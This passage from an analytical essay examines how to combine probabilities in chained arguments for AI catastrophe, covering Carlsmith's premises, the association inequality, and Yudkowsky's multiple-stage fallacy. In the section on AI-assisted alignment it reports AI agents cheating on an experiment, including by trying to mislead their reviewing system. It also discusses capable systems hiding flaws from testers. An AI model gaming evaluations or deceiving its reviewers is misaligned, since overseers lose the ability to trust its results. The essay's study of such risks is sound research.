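The clearest source of negative dependence is that people tend not to use technology they can see is dangerous. Carlsmith doesn't expect robot cleaners that kill cats to be on sale in large numbers, because nobody would want one. He also cites the 737 MAX crashes, which cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

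Suppose that in 60 of 100 possible futures, a new AI system has a dangerous flaw. Tests reveal the flaw in 40 of those 60, and the developer releases the system anyway in 10 of the 40. The flaw stays hidden in the other 20, and the developer releases the system in 18 of them. In the 40 futures without a flaw, the developer releases the system in 36. The marginal probability of release is therefore 64%, and multiplying it by the 60% probability of a flaw gives about 38%. The correct probability that the system is flawed and released is 28%, because this happens in 10 + 18 of the 100 futures.

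But if the flaw had stayed hidden in all 60 futures, the developer would have been just as willing to release a flawed system as a safe one, and the negative dependence would be gone. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to make fewer visible mistakes, because they will be better at predicting what people will catch. Developers may therefore be least deterred from releasing the most dangerous systems.

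His third premise already takes some of this deterrence into account, because it requires the unsafe systems to look attractive to deploy. A forecaster who lowers the probability of the third premise because obvious flaws put people off shouldn't apply the full discount again to the fourth. The fourth premise is estimated assuming the third is true, so the forecaster should be imagining systems whose flaws aren't obvious, or developers who don't mind obvious flaws.

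History offers examples of both restraint and inaction. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by now, and people have largely avoided human cloning. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders were hearing about it by the late 1960s, and climate change is still unsolved.

The institute's survey suggests that the world will probably get a warning about AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, far higher than the 1% or 5% given for a global catastrophe by then. Some respondents expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by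 2030.

There are already signs of this kind of caution. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and on June 12, 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't settle the survey question, because Anthropic had already released both models. These decisions support the idea that visible danger limits deployment. But they seem to have been about how people could misuse the models, so they are weaker evidence of how people would respond to an AI with the wrong goals.

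#### AI that helps with alignment

More capable AI could also speed up alignment research. In that case, Carlsmith's third premise would be less likely if his first were true, so the two would be negatively dependent.

Some experimental evidence now supports this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Their top-scoring methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen.

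The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

In the experiment most relevant to Carlsmith's argument, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

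Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The agents worked on problems that researchers already knew how to measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A new or rare problem might have no test that the agents could use to measure improvement. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and in a few cases by trying to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals.

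Even if AI speeds up alignment research, it may speed up other AI research more. Each method in the experiment took about half an hour to train. Some dangerous behavior might appear only after an AI has worked for days, so finding and fixing it would take much longer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem as a gap between what AI can do and our ability to control it, which widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. There is no agreed way to measure either one, so this description can't yet give us a number for the third premise.

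*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further danger, that AI systems might produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors, which neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could happen because much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. If the research visibly failed, developers might hold the next system back, but if they missed the errors, they would release an unsafe system believing it was safe. More capable AI would then make Carlsmith's third premise more likely, because unsafe systems would look more attractive to deploy.

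## Does assuming independence push the estimate down or up?

Multiplying the premises' marginal probabilities underestimates the chance that all of them are true if they make one another more likely, and overestimates it if they make one another less likely. Assuming independence has the opposite effect when any one of the listed events would be enough to cause catastrophe.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a workbook with instructions to consider dependencies between steps when combining likelihoods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the difficulty of modeling these dependencies as one obstacle to quantifying AI risk. The direction of the error from assuming independence is usually easier to work out than its size.

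### Two premises

With two premises, the error in the naive product is exactly their *covariance*:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

This follows from scoring each premise 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A premise's average score is then its probability. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both premises are true, so its average is P(A and B). Covariance is defined as the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B).

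In the commuter example, the covariance between rain and a late bus is 18% − 7.5%, or 10.5 percentage points, so the naive product is too low. In the example of the AI system whose visible flaws discouraged its developer from releasing it, the covariance is 28% − 38.4%, or −10.4 percentage points, so the naive product is too high.

A forecaster who can't estimate the covariance may still be able to tell its sign by asking, roughly, whether the two premises tend to be true or false together. More precisely, the covariance is positive if P(both true) × P(both false) is greater than P(only A true) × P(only B true), a test that appears in Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. On the commuter's record these products are 18% × 63% and 12% × 7%, and their difference is again 10.5%.

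### Many premises with a shared cause

For a longer list, suppose that the premises share a cause that can be weaker or stronger, such as the difficulty of alignment. Assume two things about it:

- Strengthening the cause never makes any premise less likely.
- Once we know how strong the cause is, the premises are independent of each other.

The true joint probability is then at least as high as the naive product:

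P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ≥ P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)

This is the *association inequality*. Esary and colleagues studied it at Boeing's research laboratories to learn how reliable a system is when its components don't fail independently. They call a set of quantities *associated* if any two functions that never decrease as those quantities increase have a covariance of zero or more, and they prove the inequality for any associated set of true-or-false events. Rosenbaum's *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory* (1984) shows that the two assumptions above imply such covariances. He was studying exams, where the shared cause is a student's ability and each "premise" is a correct answer to one question.

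For two premises, the proof compares two possible futures chosen at random. If alignment is harder in one of them, both premises are at least as likely there, so the two differences in probability have the same sign and their product can't be negative. The average of that product over all pairs of futures is exactly twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either.

In the hard-or-easy alignment example, each premise has an 80% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. The first two premises have a 34% chance of both being true, but multiplying their individual probabilities gives only 25%. The difference of 9 percentage points is their covariance.

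We can add the third premise by treating "the first two are both true" as a single premise. Its chance is 64% if alignment is hard and 4% if it is easy, so it also becomes more likely as the cause strengthens, and the same argument applies. We can repeat this for any number of premises.

The assumption that the premises are independent given the cause is the more doubtful of the two. If one failure prompts governments to act, the next becomes less likely even with the difficulty of alignment held fixed, and the inequality may no longer hold. Rosenbaum could test his assumptions against many students' answers, and in one example the data ruled out independence for any increasing relationship between ability and correct answers. Nobody can run that test on a chain of AI risk premises, because we can observe only one future.

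The inequality also holds if the premises depend on several independent causes, as long as each cause pushes every premise it affects in the same direction. This follows because independent quantities are associated, and so are any nondecreasing functions of associated quantities, as Esary and colleagues prove. Positive correlations between premises are therefore poor evidence that one cause lies behind them all. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023) make this point about psychological tests in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*. A test that measures several unrelated abilities can pass the usual checks for measuring a single one.

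### When the product is too high

The naive product can be too high if the shared cause makes some premises more likely and others less likely. Suppose we replace the third premise of the alignment example with "governments allow the system's release". If alignment is hard, researchers warn governments, and the chance that they allow the release is 20%, compared with 80% if alignment is easy.

Each premise still has a marginal probability of 50%, so the naive product is still 12.5%. But all three premises are true in only 80 of 1,000 futures (64 where alignment is hard and 16 where it is easy), so the joint probability is 8%. Evidence that makes a forecaster expect the tests to miss the problem should also make them expect governments to step in.

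One such premise doesn't always decide the direction. Suppose we keep it and lengthen the list with more premises that have an 80% chance if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy:

| Premises that hard alignment makes more likely | Premises that it makes less likely | Naive product | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

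With four premises pushing the other way, the naive product is too low again. The effects can also cancel. If governments have a 35% chance of allowing release when alignment is hard and a 65% chance when it is easy, the joint probability in the three-premise example is exactly 12.5%, which matches the naive product even though every pair of premises is dependent. *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that models AI risk as a network of causes, gives this kind of cancellation as one reason to state shared causes explicitly.

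An estimate can also be too high when the forecaster conditions the premises only partly. Suppose that hard alignment and intense competition each have a 50% chance, independently. An AI system is unsafe if either is present, corrections fail only if alignment is hard, and rivals refuse to slow down only if competition is intense. All three premises are true in the 25% of futures with both causes. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19%, which is too low, as it must be under the association inequality.

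If the forecaster conditions both later premises on the system being unsafe, but not on each other, each has a two-thirds chance and the product is 0.75 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 33%. This is too high because once we know that the system is unsafe and that alignment is hard, we no longer need intense competition to explain the danger, and its probability falls back from 67% to 50%. Ellis and Sijtsma use the same effect to detect separate abilities in test results. Among people with similar total scores, those who are stronger in one ability tend to be weaker in the other, even if the two are unrelated in the whole population.

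### When any one event is enough

A disjunctive argument, in which any one of several events would cause a catastrophe, has a different naive formula. The forecaster multiplies the chances that each event *doesn't* happen and subtracts the result from 1:

Naive P(at least one) = 1 − P(not A₁) × P(not A₂) × … × P(not Aₙ)

If a shared cause makes all the events more likely, its absence makes them all less likely. Esary and colleagues show that the association inequality therefore also applies to the events not happening, so the chance that none of them happens is at least the product of their individual chances of not happening. We get the naive estimate of the risk by subtracting that product from 1, so the estimate is too high.

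In the original alignment example, suppose that any one of the three events would be enough for catastrophe. Assuming independence gives a risk of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Once the correlation is included, the chance that none happens is 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³, or 26%, so the true risk is 74%.

| Events needed for catastrophe | Naive estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5% | 26% |
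| At least two | 50% | 50% |
| At least one | 87.5% | 74% |

The shared cause leaves the average number of events at 1.5 but roughly doubles both the chance that all of them happen and the chance that none do. *Hyperbolicity and stable polynomials in combinatorics and probability* (2012) gives a more general result. If, for every group of events, the probability that they all happen is at least the product of their individual probabilities, then the number of events that happen varies at least as much as it would under independence.

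Treating six positively correlated events as independent makes a forecaster underestimate the risk if a catastrophe requires all six, and overestimate it if any one is enough. Before correcting an estimate for correlation, we have to know which kind of argument produced it. Many real arguments mix the two. If a catastrophe requires an unsafe system and any one of three routes to power, correlation between the routes lowers the risk, while correlation between the unsafe system and the routes raises it.

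### How large the error gets

Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that every premise has a marginal probability of 50%. Let *s* be the gap between a premise's probability when alignment is hard and its probability when alignment is easy. For *n* premises, the true joint probability is larger than the naive product by a factor of:

½ × [(1 + s)ⁿ + (1 − s)ⁿ]

| Chance of each premise if alignment is hard / easy | 2 premises | 3 premises | 6 premises | 10 premises |
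|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 80% / 20% | 1.36 | 2.08 | 8.4 | 55 |
| 95% / 5% | 1.81 | 3.43 | 24 | 307 |

A weak cause hardly matters in a short chain, but a strong one can make a ten-step product wrong by a factor of hundreds. The gap in percentage points eventually narrows as premises are added, because both probabilities shrink. In the 80% / 20% case, the gap is 13.5 points with three premises, peaks at about 14 with four, and falls to about 5 with ten, where the naive product is 0.1% and the correct probability is 5.4%.

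For the same gap between a premise's chances when alignment is hard and when it is easy, assuming independence underestimates the joint probability by a smaller factor when the premises are likely. Suppose hard and easy alignment are equally likely, and six premises are independent once the difficulty is known. If each premise has a 98% chance when alignment is hard and an 82% chance when it is easy, the naive product is 53% and the correct probability is 59%. If the chances are 18% and 2%, the gap is still 16 points, but the correct probability is 17 times the naive product.

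Each layer of protection usually has only a small chance of failing. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on AI existential risk, warns that if safety layers aren't independent, what an assessment counts as four layers may really be only two. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, four independent layers would all fail 0.01% of the time. Two would both fail 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

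The forecaster's opinion of the shared cause matters too. Suppose three people agree that each of three premises has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if it is easy, but disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard:

| Chance that alignment is hard | Naive product | True joint probability | Truth divided by naive product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 66% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 11% | 36% | 3.4 |
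| 10% | 0.25% | 7.3% | 30 |

In relative terms, the optimist makes by far the largest mistake. Their marginal probability for each premise is only 13.5%, and most of that comes from the unlikely case in which alignment is hard. Multiplying the three probabilities counts the improbability of that case three times, although the case only has to happen once. Someone who was certain that alignment is hard, or certain that it isn't, would make no error, because the shared cause would no longer be uncertain.

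### Why correlations between pairs aren't enough

Estimating how strongly each pair of premises is correlated is enough to correct the naive product when there are only two premises, but with three or more it does not determine the joint probability.

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) traces to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein a classic example of three events that are independent in pairs but not all together. One version uses two fair coins. Let A be "the first coin lands heads", B "the second coin lands heads" and C "the coins match". Each has a 50% chance, and learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of either of the others. But if A and B are both true, C must be true as well, so the probability of all three is 25%, twice the 12.5% we would get by multiplying their individual probabilities. If we change C to "the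 coins differ", every pair is still independent, but the three can never all be true.

Positive correlation between every pair of premises doesn't settle the direction either. For example, out of 100 equally likely futures, exactly two of three premises might be true in 72, with each pair accounting for 24. All three are true in 2 futures, and none are true in the other 26. Each premise is then true in 50 futures and each pair in 26, slightly more than the 25 expected under independence. Every pair is therefore positively correlated, yet the joint probability is 2%, far below the 12.5% from multiplying the three probabilities. The association inequality rules out this pattern because it requires more than positive correlation between pairs.

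Information about pairs of premises narrows the range of their joint probability more when each premise is likely. If three premises each have a 90% chance of being true and every pair is independent, a formula from Ramachandra and Natarajan gives a minimum joint probability of 72%, and the maximum is 73%. If each premise instead has a 50% chance, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0% to 25%. A forecaster whose premises are far from certain therefore has to estimate the third premise assuming that the other two are true, which the chain rule already requires.

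### Correct conditionals need no correction

The naive product is too low if the premises are positively dependent in the way the association inequality requires. Multiplying *correct conditional* probabilities avoids this error, however strong the dependence is. Even then, the joint probability of the premises in one chain is only a lower bound on the total risk, because a catastrophe could happen by another route.

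*AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* blurs the difference between marginal and conditional probabilities when it objects to multiplying probabilities along a chain. It argues that this method implies a single path of cause and effect, and that leaving out other causes produces a systematic error. Its example starts with a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is feasible, which gives a 24% chance that AGI is built. It then adds a 60% chance that there is an incentive to build AGI. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it, which lowers the overall chance to about 17%.

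But with these new numbers, the chance that someone builds AGI, given that it is feasible, is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%. The two-step chain gives the same 17% if the forecaster uses 56% instead of 80%. The essay is right that a forecaster can realize 80% was too high by thinking about incentives. But the error was in that number, and a chain with the right number doesn't need a separate step for incentives.

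If a chain already uses the right conditional probabilities, adjusting it again for correlation creates an error. In the alignment example, the true joint probability is 26%, which is 2.08 times the naive product. Multiplying the 26% by 2.08 again would give 54%, which is impossible because each premise has only a 50% chance of being true. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is too low because his premises are correlated therefore has to show that his conditional probabilities don't fully reflect the correlation.

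The lower bound holds whether or not the premises are correlated. Accounting for a missing route means adding its probability to the total, not changing the numbers in the chain. Only the true joint probability is guaranteed to be a lower bound, so a naive product can be higher than the total risk. In the example where governments respond to warnings, the joint probability is 8%. If all other routes to catastrophe added 2 percentage points, the total risk would be 10%, which is less than the naive product of 12.5%.

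## Do people who multiply steps get answers that are too low?

A chain with the right conditional probabilities gives the right product, but people may not supply the right ones. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from 2016, argues that people who list stages and multiply them tend to end up with answers that are far too small. It gives three causes:

- People revise too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have come true.
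- They overlook other routes, so they multiply in stages that don't all have to happen.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every added stage lowers the product.

Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

### Trump's six stages

The main example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplied together, these give 1.6%, which he reported as 2%. Morris (2016), writing after Trump had won, recalls that FiveThirtyEight compared him with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose support had collapsed. In January 2016 Silver still put Trump's chances at only 12% or 13%.

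When Yudkowsky wrote the post, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. By Silver's numbers, it should have been 25%. To get near 74%, a forecaster would need about 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them.

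This comparison tests only the last two stages. If we replace Silver's 25% for those two with 74% and keep his other four numbers, the total rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, so most of the low estimate came from the early stages. The market also reflected more than Trump's survival through four stages, including how large his victories were and which rivals had dropped out. Silver couldn't have inferred all of that in advance.

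Multiplication may not have been the main problem. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that an observer could have recognized Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. It blames bias in how analysts treated the evidence, and its author admits to making a similar mistake in 2014. Such bias would also distort a direct estimate. For example, comparing Trump with Cain and Bachmann suggested a low probability without multiplying any stages.

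Kaufman objects that Yudkowsky gives only two examples, too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Yudkowsky also chose the Silver case after it had gone wrong. Even if a forecaster's 2% estimates are perfectly calibrated, about one in fifty of those events will happen, and people will write about the ones that do.

### Revising too little

Revising probabilities too little can make the final answer too low, as in the hard-or-easy alignment example. The correct probabilities for its three premises are 50%, 68% and 76.5%, which multiply to 26%. Suppose a forecaster understands that the second and third should be higher than 50% but raises them only halfway, to 59% and 63%. The product is then about 19%, which is too low by a factor of 1.4. With six premises of the same kind, the correct answer is 13%, but a forecaster who revises halfway gets 5%, which is too low by a factor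 of 2.6.

Yudkowsky thinks even people who know about this mistake find it hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than living through one. The post's second example is Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death through cryonics will one day be revived. Yudkowsky calls it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

Kaufman replies that his numbers were already conditional, as he explained in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business applied only to futures in which society hadn't already collapsed. But he concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb them, and he sees this as a reason to trust such estimates less, including his own.

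A comment under Yudkowsky's post gives an example of a connection between steps that Kaufman might have missed. Kaufman's numbers imply only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen goes well. If it did go well, there would probably be an explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and in that world somebody would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this at each of roughly 30 steps.

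Kaufman defends the general method by pointing to conversion funnels. Businesses predict how many people will become customers by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. However, a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so its numbers are already conditional on the earlier steps. People estimating AI risk have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, because there is no record of many civilizations that built advanced AI.

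Some of the dispute is about the word "fallacy". The chain rule is a theorem, so if a chain gives the wrong answer, at least one input must be wrong or the forecaster must have treated an optional stage as required. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complains that the name blurs the difference between making these mistakes and simply splitting an event into stages. Another commenter, who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembers its top forecasters using the method all the time, though this is anecdotal evidence, as is the Silver case.

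### When a surprise favors someone else's view

Disagreement gives another reason to expect people to revise too little. Most people who assign probabilities to the steps of an AI risk argument do so because someone else is much more worried than they are. If the early premises unexpectedly come true, they should trust the worried person more on the later ones, even if they still can't see what that person got right. Similarly, an investor who has lost three bets against the market should hesitate before making a fourth, even if each bet seemed sound for its own reasons.

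Suppose a skeptic gives each of three premises a 20% chance, while a pessimist gives each 90%. Both treat the premises as independent. The skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimist's picture of AI is right. Using only their own picture, the skeptic would put the chance of all three premises being true at 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the right calculation includes both pictures and gives 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.9³, or 8%. About nine tenths of that total comes from the pessimist's picture. The skeptic should give that picture a 33% chance after one premise comes true, and 69% after two.

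This only works if the two views disagree about the early premises. If both expected advanced AI by 2070, its arrival is no evidence of which one is right about alignment. Being right about one subject must also be evidence of being right about the next. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he says that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious real-world connection to timelines or to how well society responds. The best link he can find is that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

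Some people support the argument with a result from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Suppose a simple procedure produces an endless list of statements that are consistent with what the reasoner accepts. As the reasoner assumes more and more of them to be true, its probability for the next one approaches 100%, even if it doesn't understand the procedure.

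The result is correct, but it describes what happens in the limit and guarantees nothing about the first six statements, and Carlsmith's chain has only six premises. Suppose that one coin in a thousand has two heads, and we toss a coin picked at random. If it keeps landing heads, the probability of another head approaches 100%, but it is only 52% after five heads and passes 99.9% at around the twentieth. People also choose such premises by judgment, and an optimist could write an equally consistent list of reasons why everything will go well. The theorem shows that we should eventually trust a source that keeps being right, but how much we should trust it after three premises depends on how much we trusted it to begin with.

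### Avoiding extreme probabilities

For six premises to have a joint probability of 50%, their conditional probabilities must average about 89%. For ten, the average must be about 93%. Someone who is too uneasy to go above 80% on any premise can't get a joint probability higher than about 26% from six premises or 11% from ten, whatever the evidence.

Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment that supports this worry in their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Beijing, so that the odds against the truth lying beyond each value were 9 to 1. A second group saw the first group's median values and estimated the odds, and their median answer was only 3 to 1. The second group gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Asking people how likely a stated event is, as a risk chain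 does, seems to draw their answers toward 50%. The first group made the opposite mistake, since events they thought had a 10% chance happened 24% of the time.

Pulling estimates toward the middle lowers high probabilities but raises low ones, so it can make the product too high as well as too low. If six premises each deserve 90% and a cautious forecaster writes 75%, the product falls from 53% to 18%. If they each deserve 10% and the forecaster writes 25%, the product is more than 200 times too high. So this part of the fallacy applies only to someone who already has reason to think most of the premises are likely.

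Soares thinks that multiplying steps gives answers that are too low. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each of *n* premises about 50%, which pushes the answer toward 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

Carlsmith's estimate fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%, when he shortened his argument from six premises to three. If the probabilities he gave the premises had just drifted toward 50%, the estimate should have become about eight times as large. This is only a rough test, because he knew his first answer when he chose the second set of probabilities.

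Soares's own estimates show a small effect of the kind he describes. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Then he quickly estimated the six and got 69%. Dividing the argument more finely lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy. He took this as a sign that his conditional probabilities were still too low.

Soares also objects to a shorter list of steps, because catastrophe still requires every step to happen. He suggests writing survival as a chain too. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offers these numbers only as an illustration, but they put the risk of catastrophe at 77.5%, compared with the 5% that the same method can give when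 the steps lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith replies that the survival figure depends mostly on the claim that all three conditions are necessary, and that this claim is far from certain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. Treating all three conditions as necessary is the mistake of ignoring other routes to an outcome, in this case survival. He thinks each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", meaning the number of things that must go right for its conclusion to hold, and that a good list of premises should match it. Refusing to split an argument can hide how much it requires. In his view, the case for catastrophe needs at least two or three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it and die.

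Carlsmith expects missing routes to add only a little to the risk, and Kaufman says much the same about cryonics, where the main alternative he considered had less than a 0.1% chance. But Carlsmith concedes that he may not have conditioned enough in his fifth premise. He has been thinking about revising his 40% estimate for it, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more with worlds where it takes over than that estimate implies.

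### What experiments on compound events found

Psychologists have mostly found that when people judge directly how likely several things are to happen together, their answers tend to be too high.

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambles. According to Tversky and Kahneman, most people preferred drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, to drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws have a 48% chance of success, and the single draw has a 50% chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman explain both choices by *anchoring*, in which people start from the probability of one draw and don't move far enough away from it. Cohen, Chesnick and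 Haran also found that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions, in an experiment published in 1972. Their *Evaluation of compound probabilities in sequential choice* (1982) mentions a cruder error from earlier experiments, in which many people added the chances at different stages instead of multiplying them.

People seem to overestimate the chance of combined events even after practice. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, let 29 students watch marbles being drawn from five boxes and then asked them for the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. The students' answers were on average 18 percentage points too high. After a second round of watching, they ranked the combinations more accurately, but their answers were still 17 points too high. About half the time, they rated a combination as more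 likely than one of its parts, which it can't be.

Nilsson and colleagues found that most participants behaved as if they were averaging the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. With weights of 80% and 20%, for instance, chances of 50% and 80% would combine to 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. In a second experiment, participants overestimated less when a memory aid showed them the separate probabilities, which is some support for writing the steps down.

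Unlike AI risk premises, marbles drawn from separate boxes are independent. But *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) found that people overestimated joint probabilities for one-off events as well as repeated ones, whether or not the events were causally linked. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012) reports an experiment in which 39 people estimated the chances of two events and of both together. On 56% of trials, the three estimates were inconsistent. This happened more often when people judged the combination first (62%) than when they judged it last (51%).

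These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's argument because they concern a different error. The experiments show that people combine probabilities badly in their heads, which a forecaster can avoid by multiplying on paper. The multiple-stage fallacy is an error in the numbers being multiplied. A person can make both errors, giving a direct estimate that is too high and a product that is too low. The superforecasters may have done this, since their direct estimate for Carlsmith's six premises was five times the product of their separate answers.

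Research on whether splitting up a problem improves estimates is also mixed. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong found that breaking a quantity into parts and multiplying them helped when the quantity was extremely large and people knew little about it, but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. They studied quantities rather than the probabilities of events, so the result applies to chains of AI risk premises only by analogy.

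### A chain that put transformative AI below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a ten-step chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The table gives their probability for each step, conditional on the earlier steps, and the state of that step in late 2026.

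| Step | Probability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Much closer: AI agents now carry out research projects |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | True of some tasks that a computer can score; unclear for skills that need long practice in the physical world |
| Running an AI that matches a person costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | True of many computer tasks, but not yet shown for nearly all work |
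| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Not yet |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Under way, with very large spending on data centers |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments have started to restrict some models, but development continues |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | Developers have held back some models, but only briefly |
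| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | No such war so far |
| A pandemic doesn't | 90% | No such pandemic so far |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | No such depression so far |

The product is 0.4%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the five technical steps, which multiply to about 1%. The five possible derailments leave 38% of that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a total above 10% would require unreasonably high step probabilities. This argument is very close to the habit Yudkowsky warns about. Ten steps multiply to 10% if they average 79%, and whether 79% is unreasonable depends on the steps. An AI that had mastered nearly all intellectual work could help design robots and chip factories, so the robot and chip steps should look much more likely once the first three steps have come true.

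The order of the list raises a similar problem. A war that destroyed the main chip factories would probably prevent the enormous growth in chip production. If that growth has already happened, such a war is less likely to have occurred, so the 70% for avoiding one should be higher. The 70% is right only if the estimates for the technical steps already assumed peace.

Events since 2023 bear mostly on the first three steps. For example, AI agents did alignment research in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. Treating the algorithms as certain raises the estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%. Treating all three steps as certain raises it to 10%, and also giving robots and chips 90% each raises it to 30%.

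The peaceful years since the essay appeared have made much less difference. If the risk of war were spread evenly up to the end of 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would only raise the 70% to about 74%. The forecast can't be proved right before 2043, and robots could still delay everything. But it now depends heavily on numbers that are much harder to defend than they were in 2023.

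### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A more recent dispute concerns the risk itself. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and answered it with a five-stage chain. Max Harms, who researches alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, published a long reply that sets out the numbers:

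| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

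The numbers in the last column multiply to 2.6%. The blogger considers this an appalling level of risk and says the world should do much more about it.

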